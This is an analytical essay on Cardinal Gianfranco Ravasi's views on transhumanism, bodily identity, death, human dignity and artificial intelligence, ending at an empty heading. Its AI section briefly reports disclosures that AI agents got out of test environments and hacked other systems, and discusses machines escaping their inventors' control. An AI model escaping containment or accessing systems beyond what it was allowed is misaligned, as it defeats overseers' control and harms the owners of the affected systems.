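# Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi on transhumanism, the posthuman and human dignity

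## Ravasi's career and his definition of transhumanism

Gianfranco Ravasi, born in Merate in northern Italy in 1942, is a Catholic cardinal and biblical scholar. He taught Old Testament interpretation at the theological faculty in Milan and was prefect of the city's Ambrosian Library from 1989 to 2007. In September 2007 Benedict XVI made him president of the Pontifical Council for Culture, the Vatican department for dialogue with other cultures and with non-believers, and in 2010 made him a cardinal. Ravasi led the Council until June 2022, when Pope Francis merged it into a larger department. During those years he founded the Courtyard of the Gentiles, a forum in which believers and non-believers debate, and the Council devoted its 2017 assembly to genetics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence. He quotes novelists, films and rock songs almost as readily as scripture, and he writes for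 newspapers including *Avvenire*, the daily of the Italian bishops, and the business paper *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

Transhumanism is a movement that aims to use science and technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing, disease and weak memory. Much of the dispute about it is about human enhancement, which means changing a healthy body or mind to give it abilities beyond the normal, rather than treating illness.

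A cardinal's lecture or column is not official Church teaching, and Catholics are free to disagree with Ravasi's talks. The talks also do not go through the formal approval that a recent Vatican commission document on humanity's future did. The International Theological Commission (2026), a body of theologians under the head of the Vatican's doctrinal office, discussed that document from 2022 to 2025, approved it unanimously and then submitted it to that head, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, for his approval. A text from a body Ravasi founded, such as the Courtyard's document on AI, does not necessarily give his own opinion.

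### The Madrid lecture

Ravasi's fullest treatment of transhumanism is a lecture he gave at a congress on the subject, held from 29 to 31 May 2019 at the Comillas Pontifical University, a Jesuit university in Madrid. According to the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2018), the organisers wanted an academic examination of the movement's main theses from scientific, anthropological, legal, ethical and theological perspectives. They invited supporters as well as critics. Julian Savulescu and Anders Sandberg of Oxford took part, and Universidad Austral's *Mariano Asla took part in a conference on Transhumanism in Madrid* (2019) counts both among the movement's most outstanding figures.

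*Avvenire* printed an extract from Ravasi's lecture on the eve of the congress, under the title *«Transumano» o «postumano», purché resti umano. Oltre il sogno del Golem* ("'Transhuman' or 'posthuman', so long as it stays human"; Ravasi, 2019), and announced that he would speak at the close. The journal *Pensamiento* published the whole lecture in 2022 with a note calling it the "introductory" address. He probably spoke at the close, since a photograph in Periódico Avenida shows him at the final session and he refers in the lecture to what the other speakers have already described. The extract and the later printing agree almost sentence for sentence, so the 2022 text is good evidence of his views in 2019 but not of whether they changed afterwards.

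The printed version, Ravasi (2022), in *Una mirada panorámica y simbólica sobre el transhumanismo*, begins with Goethe, who in 1825 combined "velocity" and "Lucifer" into the adjective *veloziferisch* to describe an age that lets nothing ripen. Five parts follow. In the first, on postmodernity, Ravasi describes a culture so keen to leave the past behind that "post-" has become its mantra. In the second, he surveys genetics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, raising many questions about each but offering hardly any conclusions. The third concerns amortality, life prolonged indefinitely by technical means, which he distinguishes from the immortality of the soul. He does not discuss transhumanism itself until the fourth part. The fifth is an appendix on human nature, in which he looks for common ground in the dignity of the person in relation to others.

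Before defining transhumanism, Ravasi presents it as the newest in a line of "posts", a successor to the postmodern loss of fixed points. A historian starting from biology or the Enlightenment would have traced it to different origins.

### Scientific project and philosophical version

Ravasi defines transhumanism by contrasting it with posthumanism. Transhumanism, he suggests, would refer to a scientific project, while posthumanism would be "the more philosophical version", with a more global vision and even some hypotheses about the last things. He adds that writers sometimes use the two words as synonyms but more often use "posthumanism" for the theory underlying transhumanism, and that both are attempts to move beyond classical humanism, with its strong focus on the human being. He puts the distinction in the conditional, complains that the literature is rather confused, and writes "trans-/posthumanism"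 as a single compound for the rest of the lecture.

Ravasi traces the term "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who coined it in *Religion without Revelation* in 1927 and wrote an essay on it thirty years later. He then turns to 1998, when Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, later renamed Humanity+. The association used Huxley's word as the name of a movement for human beings to direct their own evolution.

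Ravasi includes under transhumanism the cyborg, reconstructive and cosmetic surgery, machines that take over human operations, advances in neuroscience, and devices joined to the body to strengthen healthy organs as well as repair deficient ones. He grants that the category includes real and beneficial achievements as well as scenarios closer to science fiction, and says one can find the overall picture disquieting without being a technophobe. Earlier in the lecture, he acknowledges that genetic research aims to eliminate disease and that robotics does undoubted good in medicine. But because his category covers both reconstructive surgery and the redesign of the species, it is hard to say exactly what he objects to.

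Ravasi objects that transhumanists want to go beyond *homo faber*, man the maker, and turn him into *homo creator*. A maker works on a world he has received, while in the Bible it is God who creates. Ravasi has already asked whether redesigning the genome suits a creature made in God's image or repeats Adam's wish to be "like God". His use of *homo creator* suggests the second answer, but he gives no argument for it here.

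Ravasi's other image is the Golem, the artificial being of Jewish legend. He thinks the bolder scenarios continue the legend's dream of a little man resembling *homo sapiens*, with an autonomy that present robots lack. The legend fits this comparison less well than he implies. In Bostrom's account in *A history of transhumanist thought* (2005), the early golem could not speak and was a sign of its maker's wisdom and holiness. Only later storytellers punished the maker for overreaching. Ravasi's nearly human, self-directing golem comes more from these later tales and modern fiction.

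### When Huxley coined the word

The date of 1927 is wrong. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, found the word "transhumanism" in a private note that Huxley wrote on 11 February 1951, after coming across "transhuman" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*. Huxley proposed it in the note as a name for "the religion of the future". He first used it in public that April, in a lecture in Washington, and it reached a wide readership in 1957 through his essay "Transhumanism".

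Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot 'transhumanisme'*, trace the mistake to the 1957 revised edition of Huxley's *Religion without Revelation*, which contains the word "transhumanism", although the 1927 original does not. They also note that Bostrom gave the 1927 date in his history of the movement, though a later reprint has 1957. Ravasi therefore repeated a minor error that Bostrom, a founder of the World Transhumanist Association, had helped to spread. Huxley's ideas were older than his word for them. Dunér shows that he developed much of the same vision from the 1920s under the name "scientific humanism".

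Ravasi's history of the word leaves out Huxley's forerunners, several of whom were religious. Dante coined the verb *trasumanar* for passing beyond the human condition on the way to God. The Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall wrote in 1940 of a transhumanism in Saint Paul. The French engineer Jean Coutrot used *transhumanisme* in a lecture in May 1939, in a circle that read the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Teilhard himself wrote in 1949 of each person's chance to "trans-humanise" himself. Dard and Moatti conclude that the religious and secular senses coexisted until the 1960s. Ravasi, speaking at a Jesuit university, mentions neither Dante nor Teilhard, which makes the word seem more foreign to Christianity than its history warrants.

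### Whether transhumanists have a philosophy

Ravasi's broadest criticism is that trans-/posthumanism tends to follow the experimental method of science and technology without posing serious philosophical questions or premises, let alone theological ones, "at least at a systematic level". He finds only general postulates behind it, often "vague and mythical".

Taken literally, Ravasi's charge is wrong, because Huxley introduced transhumanism in 1951 as a philosophy. Huxley sorted the major philosophical systems by whether they saw the world as unified or dual, and as fixed or in process. He put Aquinas with Plato and Descartes among the static dualists, and said transhumanism filled the empty category, a unified world in process. Ravasi omits the period between Huxley's essay and the association of 1998, when Max More, founder of the Extropy Institute, wrote "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist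 Philosophy" (1990). Bostrom, himself a philosopher, traces the movement back through Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, Francis Bacon and Kant, and finds it at least as close to John Stuart Mill as to Nietzsche. Ravasi also says that transhumanists do not attend to ethical consequences, but Bostrom's history discusses eugenics at some length, including the forced sterilisation of some 64,000 people in the United States.

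Bostrom also openly states the premise that Ravasi suspects goes unstated. If human beings consist of matter that obeys the same physical laws as everything else, he reasons, then it should in principle be possible to manipulate human nature as we manipulate other objects. An opponent can reject the claim that human beings consist only of such matter, as a believer in an immaterial soul would, or accept it and reply that being able to change human nature does not settle whether anyone should.

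The charge that transhumanism lacks philosophical premises still has some force, because citing Pico and Kant as ancestors neither defends their views nor shows that a person remains the same after heavy alteration of body or brain. A page later, Ravasi makes a complaint more worth debating. He writes that critics may see in trans-/posthumanism a variant, "perhaps more scientific and up to date", of a materialist view of the human being, and he calls that view implicitly philosophical. This contradicts the earlier charge, since a movement that rests on materialism has a philosophical premise.

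### One label for two movements

Ravasi's compound word is more problematic than his date. Writers in Italian theology and philosophy had already warned that "posthuman" was used for many different ideas. *Umano e postumano*, from the journal CredereOggi, describes it as a word shared by different philosophical approaches. Grion (2017), in *Guerra ai limiti. Sulle filosofie dell'immortalità terrena*, refers to a "posthumanist archipelago" and distinguishes posthumanism from transhumanism.

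Rosi Braidotti and Francesca Ferrando, the best-known philosophers of critical posthumanism, want to stop treating the human being as central, and they reject the division of mind from body as part of the humanism they are leaving. Henry, in *Postumanesimo, transumanesimo, umanesimo digitale*, describes a similar ecological posthumanism, in which the human species is structurally related to its environment. Transhumanists, by contrast, mostly want to extend human powers. Some scholars therefore call transhumanism "humanism on steroids", according to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology. Transhumanists claim the humanist heritage but also promise a radical break from humanity.

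Ravasi attributes two views to his compound of transhumanism and posthumanism: a revolt against human-centred humanism and, citing unnamed critics, a dualism like Plato's and Descartes's that treats the body as a prosthesis. Hardly anyone holds both views. The revolt fits Braidotti, while the dualism fits a transhumanist who hopes to copy a mind onto a computer. Ravasi's account in effect attributes this dualism to Braidotti and Ferrando, who attack it.

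In Ravasi's defence, he separates the two words before joining them, presents the lecture as a free synthesis, and softens the charge of dualism with a "perhaps". Transhumanists and critical posthumanists also both reject a fixed human essence. Dunér counts that denial among the general tenets of present-day transhumanism, and critical posthumanists start from it. This shared denial is what Ravasi most needs for his appendix on human nature, so the compound is fair enough there, but he should have dropped it when making the charge about the body.

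### What organised transhumanists believed

Ravasi offers no evidence about the people who joined the movement, but Campa (2026) does in *Transumanesimo e religioni*. Campa is a sociologist who has spent years in transhumanist associations, and he acknowledges the risk of bias. He reanalyses three surveys that the World Transhumanist Association conducted of its members and a smaller survey from 2012. The association's figures, in per cent of respondents, were as follows.

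| Self-description | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular or atheist, total | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| Atheist | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Religious or spiritual, total | 26 | 24 | 31 |
| Catholic | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Buddhist | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Other or don't know | 10 | 14 | 5 |

In 2007 the association reached 3,737 members by e-mail, and 760 replied, about one in five. About 90 per cent of respondents were men. Campa points out that part of the rise in religious answers probably comes from new options on the form, such as "Mormon" and "pantheist". The 2012 survey used coarser categories and found that 81 per cent were non-religious and 9.5 per cent Christian. These samples are self-selected and come from the movement's early years, and Campa does not claim that they describe transhumanists now.

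Even so, they count against Ravasi's "let alone theological". The association's founders wrote in 2003 that some forms of religion were fully compatible with transhumanism, and excluded only fanaticism, superstition and intolerance. A Mormon Transhumanist Association joined in 2006, and a Christian one followed in the mid-2010s with a five-point creed that presents science and technology as a natural consequence of being made in God's image. Some of this theology was circulating well before Ravasi spoke in Madrid, though he could reasonably consider it poor.

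The surveys only partly support Ravasi on materialism. Most members were secular, and atheists were the largest single group. But "secular" and "agnostic" describe views on religion, and nobody asked respondents whether they thought a human being was nothing more than a body. Campa also reports that some members, including atheists, doubt that a digital copy of a mind would be the same person ("that wouldn't be you").

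## His arguments about the body, death and dignity

Like the transhumanists who doubted that a digital copy of their mind would still be them, Ravasi thinks that a person's identity depends on the body. He also makes arguments about death and dignity.

Memory implants, which Ravasi mentions only in passing, are a good test for all of his arguments. Ravasi (2018), in *The New Socio-Cultural Paradigms and the Role of Jesuit Universities*, lists a chip implanted to strengthen memory among the new technologies, and he lists it again in Madrid. Suppose a brain infection destroys much of a woman's memory and a chip restores it. Some years later her doctors reset the same chip, and she remembers far more than a healthy person can.

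### Having a body and being one

Ravasi argues that a person both has a body and is a body. He takes this premise from phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and names the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A person has a body in that she can look at her hand, wash it or let a surgeon operate on it, and she is a body because she thinks and acts with it. Transhumanists, in Ravasi's view, recognise only the having. They treat the body as an object at its owner's disposal, a "posthesis", in a pun on "prosthesis" that he borrows from Christopher Hook. But if the person is also her body, a change to the body may change the person. Ravasi concludes that transhumanists cut the knot between having and being with a stroke of the sword, "or of the scalpel", without concern for how this affects the identity of the person who undergoes it.

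This argument covers too much. If a person is her body, then a hip replacement, a pregnancy and a stroke change her too, and nobody refuses a hip replacement for that reason. Merleau-Ponty's own work also poses a difficulty for Ravasi. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), he describes a blind man whose stick has stopped being an object for him and become part of how he feels his way about. A well-fitted implant might likewise stop being something its owner has and become part of what she is. The second premise also doesn't fit every transhumanist. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom (2005) holds that what we are depends on our technological and social surroundings as well as our DNA, and someone who believes that has good reason to ask how a new device will change what its user is.

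Ravasi can answer that he is complaining about an unasked question, not forbidding anything. He comes close to this in *Los nuevos desafíos del diálogo entre la moral y la ciencia* (Ravasi 2014), his address on receiving an honorary doctorate at the University of Deusto. He says there that intervention in a person's genetic text is positive but delicate, that its limits are fluid, and that it could lead people to "unduly" manipulate the person's identity and autonomy. "Unduly" implies that some such changes are acceptable. This makes the argument more reasonable but much weaker, because a surgeon learns from it that she should ask who will result from the change, but not which answers should make her stop.

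In Madrid, Ravasi says that any structural change to the brain and mind, however the two are connected, raises the question of redefining the human being. By that standard, restoring the woman's memory is as serious as raising it above normal. He could still distinguish the two cases, because she and her family can compare her after the repair with the person she was before the infection, but nobody can say what she is supposed to be like after an upgrade.

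### Dualism and materialism together

Ravasi's charge of materialism seems to undermine the charge of dualism that his argument about the body depends on. A dualist thinks the mind is distinct from the body, while a materialist thinks only matter exists. A materialist who identifies a person with her living brain and body already agrees with Ravasi that she is a body.

Functionalism does attract both charges. Functionalists define a mind by what it does, whatever it is made of, so in principle the same mind could run on a brain or on a computer. A functionalist who hopes to upload himself may think that only matter exists and still treat any particular body as replaceable. Eighteen months before Madrid, in Agenzia SIR's interview *New scenarios*, Ravasi warned of "functionalist reductionism" about mind and brain. In Madrid he did not use the term, and he made the two charges without connecting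 them.

Ravasi also does not settle on one view of the mind. He describes two Christian traditions without choosing between them, and contrasts both with a "physicalist" model that reduces mind to neurons. The "Platonic-Christian" tradition puts soul and brain on different levels, while the "Aristotelian-Christian" one says the mind is essentially autonomous but needs the brain as an "instrumental condition". The first is a form of dualism, so he is blaming transhumanists for something he counts among Christian traditions. Even the second, as he words it, seems to treat the brain as something a person has rather than something a person is.

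Ravasi's best formulation comes from the French theologian Gustave Martelet, whom he quoted at Deusto. For Martelet, the brain makes acts of the spirit possible and those acts belong to another order, yet the spirit can never free itself from the body. Older Catholic doctrine ties soul and body more closely. According to *The Catholic Herald* (2025), the soul is the form of the body, the principle that makes it alive, so whoever damages the body damages the soul. The Council of Vienne endorsed this doctrine in 1311–12. On that view a person is a body but not only matter, and the *Herald* allows that technology may have some legitimate uses. Ravasi needs something like this view of the person to make both his charges at once, but he did not spell it out in Madrid.

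He tends to argue by example. In a column for *Il Sole 24 Ore*, Ravasi (2021) praises the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux for refusing to reduce the mind to the brain's neural system, and quotes him as writing that a mind without emotions is only "a soul of ice". But emotions have mechanisms in the brain, which LeDoux became known for tracing. LeDoux's remark is an objection to seeing the mind as cold calculation, and a materialist can make the same objection.

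### Death and amortality

Ravasi begins his argument about death with Pascal, who held that human beings differ from material things because we know we have to die. Ravasi says the unease this knowledge causes is part of the structure of being human. He claims that present-day society avoids this unease, either through distraction or by trusting technology to let us live without ageing. But he argues that technology can offer only amortality, not immortality. He credits the word "amortality" to Ivan Illich and Edgar Morin and takes it from a 2011 report in *Time*. On this argument, technology hides the question of death without answering it, which leaves people less prepared for death and more alone when they face it.

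Ravasi calls the resulting society a "postmortal society", a term he borrows from a 2008 book by the Canadian sociologist Céline Lafontaine. She writes that postmortality begins where the borders between life and death become so entangled that some people consider overcoming them. Doppiozero reports that Luciano Manicardi, prior of the Italian monastic community of Bose, also took the term from Lafontaine, to describe a society that no longer sees death as a natural limit on our power.

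Ravasi compares postmortality with "realised eschatology", the view, which he finds in John's Gospel, that eternal life has already begun for those who believe and love. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with death, judgement and the life to come. He sees postmortality as a "secular" and materialist version of the realised kind, because it too moves into present life what people used to expect after death. The comparison is clever but weak. In John the believer still dies, and what has begun is a bond with God that death does not end. Transhumanists hope to avoid death itself, which no one has yet done, so their hope is closer to the older expectation of an end still to come.

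The argument also conflates the wish to live longer in good health with the wish to deny death. A woman of 120 with a sound heart is still mortal and may know it. Bostrom lists ageing with cancer, malaria and dementia among nature's "poisoned" gifts, and adds that life expectancy has already tripled since the Pleistocene without dehumanising anyone. Ravasi himself calls regenerative medicine important. His evidence for lonely dying also gives his argument little support. He cites the sociologist Norbert Elias, who wrote in 1982 that people had never died so silently and hygienically or been so alone, and says that Tolstoy anticipated this in *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*. But Tolstoy published the story in 1886, long before biotechnology could have caused such deaths.

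Ravasi could reply with a distinction from his own text. He writes that people want first to remove death "chronologically", by lengthening life, and then "ideologically", by striking it from the programme of existence. He could accept the first and object only to the second, but he would then have to show that the first leads to the second, and he offers no evidence that it does.

His columns for *Il Sole 24 Ore* contain a better argument. Ravasi (2016) wrote that people must learn to help the dying and to meet their own death with courage, and recalled Gilgamesh, whom a plant from the Island of the Blessed could not save. In a column for the season when Italians visit their dead, Ravasi (2020) quoted the prayer "Teach us to number our days" from Psalm 90, which is also his source in Madrid for the human span of seventy or eighty years. A woman who will live to 150 can still number her days,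 but someone whose life has no set end cannot, and may forever put off the choices that a short life forces on the rest of us. A transhumanist could answer that nobody knows the number now, and that accidents would still kill the amortal.

Ravasi's further reason, which will persuade mainly believers, appears to be that finitude turns people towards God. Writing about a poem from the First World War, Ravasi (2024) finds a longing for the divine hidden in "mortal things". Yet he does not claim that religion has settled the matter. In a review of two books on death, Ravasi (2019) describes the fear of it as the most powerful blackmail hanging over humanity, and says the answers to what comes afterwards are bound to remain unresolved. If he is right, it is understandable that people look to medicine.

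This argument hardly applies to the memory chip. Enhanced memory does not lengthen the woman's life, and if she were dying, restored memory would help her do what Ravasi recommends, because she would recognise the people she was leaving. The argument would apply only if she believed the chip's records would let her survive death. Ravasi calls downloading a brain to a digital system "more problematic" than implants.

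### Two traditions of human nature

Ravasi's argument about dignity depends on a concept of human nature. He asks whether people who disagree about values can still share one, and looks back at two traditions, which he pictures as rivers.

In the first, which begins with Aristotle, human nature is an objective part of reality, and what a human being is determines how she ought to live. Ravasi quotes the medieval maxim *agere sequitur esse*, "acting follows being", and explains it as meaning that duty follows from being. But the Latin means only that a thing acts according to what it is, which does not tell us how it ought to act, and critics of Aristotle dispute this step. According to Ravasi, the tradition lost influence when Descartes and his successors put the thinking subject, and then personal freedom, at the centre.

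The second tradition comes from Kant. The moral law comes from the subject's own practical reason, which issues an unconditional "you must". Ravasi names the golden rule and the principle of treating people as ends among the general norms that guide its content. (Kant himself thought the golden rule too trivial to serve as a principle.) In Ravasi's view, this tradition dissolved as well, once secular societies began to settle moral questions by consensus and usefulness, and multicultural ones acquired several moralities along with several religions. He thinks only procedure or prevailing custom remains, and he quotes Hobbes's claim that authority, not truth, makes the law.

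This is a history of what people came to believe, and it does not show that either tradition is mistaken. Kant's also has more influence today than Ravasi allows. Medical researchers must ask for consent largely because, as Kant argued, it is wrong to use people merely as means.

### Dignity through relation

Ravasi's proposal keeps something of both traditions. It unites dignity, which he treats as objective, with the person, who is a subject, by way of the relation to one's neighbour. Human nature, he writes, is "not monadic but dialogical", and he credits the project to personalist philosophers such as Buber, Mounier, Lévinas and Ricoeur. He puts it more simply in a column on Buber. Adam had God to talk to, the beauty of creation and the company of animals, Ravasi (2022) writes, and still asked for a companion, a "Thou" to love. (In Genesis it is God who remarks that the man is alone.)

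Ravasi finds the same idea in Genesis 1:27, where he takes "male and female" to explain what God's image is. In Madrid he says that human transcendence lies not only in the soul but also in the love and fruitful giving that unite man and woman. The English text of his 2018 lecture reads "not so much in the soul", which gives the relationship more weight than the soul. The difference may come from translation, but it matters because a person has a soul whatever their relationships.

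He then adds older ethical ideas to the proposal. Justice always concerns another person, and it requires us to recognise the dignity everyone has by belonging to humanity. The Ten Commandments protect life, honour, freedom and property. The golden rule and "love your neighbour as yourself" add reciprocity, and giving one's life for another goes beyond reciprocity. He takes from Ricoeur the idea that the dialogue of "I" and "you" includes a third party, which is all of humanity, including people one will never meet.

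If dignity came from taking part in relationships, a man in a permanent coma would have less of it, because he cannot love anyone or answer when someone speaks to him. So would celibate people such as Ravasi, if the relationship in question is "fruitful giving" between man and woman. Ravasi might reply that the man in the coma is still somebody's son and some nurse's patient, but this fails if everyone has abandoned him. A better reply is that he still belongs to humanity, the third party, and that this is enough. But then he has dignity because he is human, and the relation only explains what others owe him. This is ontological dignity, which every human being has "by simply existing", in the words of a papal message from the Vatican (2024).

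Enhanced people pose the opposite difficulty. They can love and keep promises, so the relational part of Ravasi's account easily includes them, but his appeal to common humanity may not. In both lectures he asks whether people with redesigned genomes would still count as *Homo sapiens sapiens* and whether they would need an ethical identity of their own, but he answers neither question. If they were not human, and dignity came only from belonging to humanity, they would have none. He could avoid this by granting dignity to anyone who is either human or capable of love and justice. That would extend dignity beyond our species, which he gives no sign of wanting to do.

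### Bostrom's case for posthuman dignity

Bostrom wants to extend dignity to posthumans. His 2005 paper is a reply to Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and other opponents of enhancement. He distinguishes dignity as moral status, an inalienable right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence or nobility, and argues that posthumans could have both. Fukuyama seems to fear that if new kinds of person were admitted, others, perhaps infants or disabled people, would lose their standing. Bostrom replies that moral standing is not a fixed quantity. Western societies extended it to men without property, to women and to non-white people without reducing anyone else's. He holds that dignity consists in what we are and have the potential to become, whatever our pedigree or origin.

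Ravasi could not accept that last claim as it stands, because being made in God's image is partly a matter of origin. The claim is also a weak point in Bostrom's account, because a patient in the last stage of Alzheimer's disease has lost most of her abilities and will not regain them. Bostrom says only that the status of such borderline cases is perhaps a separate issue, but Ravasi's appeal to common humanity covers her without further argument. Charles Rubin also criticizes Bostrom's treatment of dignity as excellence. In The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom*, a reply to a later essay, he objects that Bostrom borrows the idea from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai but ignores passages in which Kolnai warns against just such a posthuman world.

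Bostrom deals with inequality better than Ravasi, who asks what will happen between enhanced and "normal" people but does not pursue the question. Bostrom expects a continuum of abilities rather than two hostile species, and points out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already enslave the shortest tenth but do not. He concedes that discrimination could become serious, and recommends social remedies instead of bans. Ravasi's principles of justice and the golden rule would support the same remedies.

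Of Ravasi's three arguments, the one about dignity is the most useful for the woman with the chip. Her dignity was never in doubt, whether she had forgotten her husband's name or could repeat everything he had ever said. The chip changes her life with him. Restoring her memory gives them back a shared past, but perfect recall of every quarrel might wreck the marriage. One could also object that the upgrade was unjust if only the rich could buy it or employers began to demand it. None of these reasons depends on whether the chip exceeds what is natural.

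### Where Ravasi judges and where he asks

Ravasi does not work through a case like this himself. He made his judgements over several years, and they vary with the occasion. For instance, according to a June report by the Catholic news site Crux (2017), he told the newspaper *La Repubblica* that substantial intervention in the nervous system is often valuable as therapy but is also "a real anthropological leap" that concerns freedom, guilt and conscience.

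| Intervention | What Ravasi says | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic medicine | Less problematic | Ravasi at Deusto, 2014 |
| Intervening in a person's genes | Positive but delicate | Ravasi at Deusto, 2014 |
| Changing the nervous system | Often valuable, but a leap | Crux, June 2017 |
| Intervening in the brain to increase memory | A "disturbing possibility" | Agenzia SIR, November 2017 |
| Chip to strengthen memory | Listed without a verdict | Ravasi in 2018, Ravasi in Madrid |
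| Downloading a brain | "More problematic" | Ravasi in 2018 |
| Redesigning the genome | Asks whether it repeats Adam's sin | Ravasi in 2018, Ravasi in Madrid |

Ravasi comes closest to a verdict on the upgraded chip when he calls it "disturbing", a word he did not repeat in the later lectures. He is consistently more sympathetic to repair than to enhancement, but the line between them is hard to draw. If doctors set the chip to give a woman of eighty the memory she had at thirty, they would be restoring something she has lost and also exceeding what is normal for her age.

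Some Catholics find this reticence frustrating. The College of Cardinals Report, a site critical of Ravasi, finds little evidence of definitive statements from him on non-negotiable moral norms and public policy. He has a principled defence, since he said at Deusto that a true scientist asks the right questions but need not have every answer. But other Church voices have been more specific. A 2004 document of the International Theological Commission, quoted by Crux, says that people may sacrifice fundamental human faculties only to preserve life. It also requires that the patient consent, that the chance of success be proportionate and that there be no alternative. Ravasi offers no such rules for the chip or anything else.

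Ravasi leaves most open the theological question of whether redesigning the genome is work for God's image and deputy or repeats the sin of Genesis 3. His language elsewhere leans towards the second view. He told *La Repubblica* that biotechnology is turning humanity from a "guardian of nature" into a "kind of creator". But at Deusto he called modern man a "re-creator" of himself because of cosmetic surgery as well as genetic engineering, so the term cannot by itself mark a sin.

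The two halves of his question also need not exclude each other. A king's deputy may change a good deal without claiming the crown, so correcting a gene that causes disease could be the deputy's work and redesigning the species the usurper's. Ravasi's remarks on repair suggest this distinction, but he never uses them to answer the question. Bostrom sets aside in a parenthesis the worry that posthumans might offend a supernatural being.

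## What he says about artificial intelligence

Ravasi also raises more questions about artificial intelligence than he answers. He was already discussing it in the first half of 2017. In her interview with him for *La Repubblica* that June, Dusi (2017) mentions a standing round table on science and religion that had just debated AI and the relation between human beings and humanoids. She describes him as looking for allies, including atheists and scientists, among people who still have faith in human beings and their thinking.

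### The assembly of 2017

Ravasi's council held its assembly on the future of humanity in Rome from 15 to 18 November 2017, where scientists described the state of their research to cardinals, theologians and philosophers. In an interview with Agenzia SIR afterwards, Ravasi calls AI's effects on daily life unquestionably positive, but he also asks whether we are really sure that neural networks, built to mimic the brain, will never escape their inventors' control. He does not say how that might happen or how to prevent it, and he does not repeat the question in Madrid.

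His more concrete worry is who understands and controls the technology. He fears that only an elite of scientists and technologists will see what is coming, although it will affect everyone. He says that real power now lies with companies such as Google and Microsoft, which can influence opinion and create new myths, and that young people are the most exposed. He also criticises some religious people for still deploring or mocking the new science.

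Ravasi calls the whole change the "Fourth Revolution", after those of Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis. Freud listed the first three in 1917, putting his own work third, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi popularised the fourth. According to Floridi (2024), Copernicus moved us from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the animal world and Freud from the centre of our own minds. Floridi adds that the computing pioneer Alan Turing has now moved us from the centre of the infosphere, the world of information we live in.

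Ravasi uses the word "infosphere" but does not mention Floridi or Turing, and he does not present the fourth revolution as a blow to human pride. He describes it as a change of surroundings, in which even people who grew up without digital platforms now live inside them. This describes social media well, but Ravasi here avoids the harder question of what still sets human beings apart if machines can reason. He took up that question directly only in 2024.

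### Work, values and self-awareness in Madrid

In the 2019 lecture, Ravasi grants that increasingly autonomous machines do good in medicine, industry and administration, then discusses work. In Genesis, Adam tills and keeps the garden and names the animals, and Ravasi counts such work as part of becoming human. If he is right, an income from the state would not fully make up for a lost job. But plenty of paid work does not make people more human, and Ravasi does not distinguish work like Adam's from work people would gladly hand over to machines.

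He also says that some machines can already "appropriate" the word and produce information on their own. He said this three and a half years before ChatGPT's release. He was right to see this as more than a technical advance, since naming things is one of the human tasks he had just cited from Genesis.

Ravasi asks which moral values people can program into a machine whose decisions affect human lives. Developers today mostly train AI models on examples and on people's judgements of the models' answers, rather than writing values into the code as rules, so nobody can simply read a model's values off the program. This makes his question harder, because someone must decide whose judgements to use and then check that the model still follows them in situations the training did not cover. Ravasi suggests no values at this point, though he discusses justice and the golden rule later in the lecture.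 His relational view of dignity would also support the demand that a patient refused a hospital bed by a machine should be able to dispute the decision with a human being, though he does not make this demand himself.

"Strong AI" troubles Ravasi most. He asks what such a machine will think of itself, whether it will recognise that it has an "I", and whether it will achieve some kind of conscious life. He adds that the prospect calls for "a certain demystification" as well as new reflection, but he does not demystify it himself.

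Other Catholics have been less cautious. *Macchine coscienti*, published by the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica, argues that machines will never be self-conscious, even in principle. A Catholic who holds that the soul is the form of a living body has a ready reason to agree, but Ravasi does not use it. Leaving the question open is reasonable because scientists do not agree on what produces consciousness, but he could have told his audience why he thought it was open.

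### Strong AI and general intelligence

Ravasi writes "artificial general intelligence or Strong AI" as if both terms meant a machine autonomous enough to improve itself and reach "a certain self-awareness". The philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" in 1980 as a name for the claim, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, whether or not it is conscious.

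If a system handled a hospital's diagnoses, accounts and legal work as well as the staff do, and could learn any other intellectual job, but experienced nothing, it would be AGI without a mind in Searle's sense. It could still put the staff out of work, apply bad values or get out of control. A much simpler machine that did nothing useful but felt pain wouldn't threaten anyone's job, but we might owe it something.

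Ravasi's worries about work, values and control are about machines like the hospital system, while his questions about an "I" are about machines like the one in pain. Many futurists also use the two terms interchangeably, but the confusion is more harmful in his case because it makes control look like a problem that arises only with consciousness. The word "self-awareness" adds to the confusion, since a program can keep an accurate record of its own errors and settings without feeling anything.

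### Robots and "primary human impulses"

When he compares transhumanist hopes with the Golem, Ravasi says that the robots of 2019 lack the autonomy people dream of, because they still depend on "primary human impulses". He may have meant that a person has to start the machine and give it a purpose. This is still largely true of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps using tools such as a web browser. If he meant that a person has to direct each step, the remark is out of date, because an agent may work for hours on a task it has been given, writing programs, running them and correcting its own mistakes.

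AI companies have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. A human impulse at the start evidently does not guarantee human control afterwards. Ravasi's 2017 question about networks escaping their inventors was therefore a better guide than his 2019 remark. The question matters regardless of whether any of those agents was conscious.

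Several of Ravasi's other questions would remain open even if AI became more capable. An AI agent may talk fluently about itself because it was trained on text by people who do, so its fluency does not show that it has an "I". Nor can we tell from an agent's ability which values it should follow, or whether people who no longer needed to work would live well. Ravasi also asks whether one can understand "the fullness" of a human being through physical structure and technical categories alone. We could not answer that by building a machine that beat us at every task, unless being human consists in performing tasks.

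### The 2022 interview

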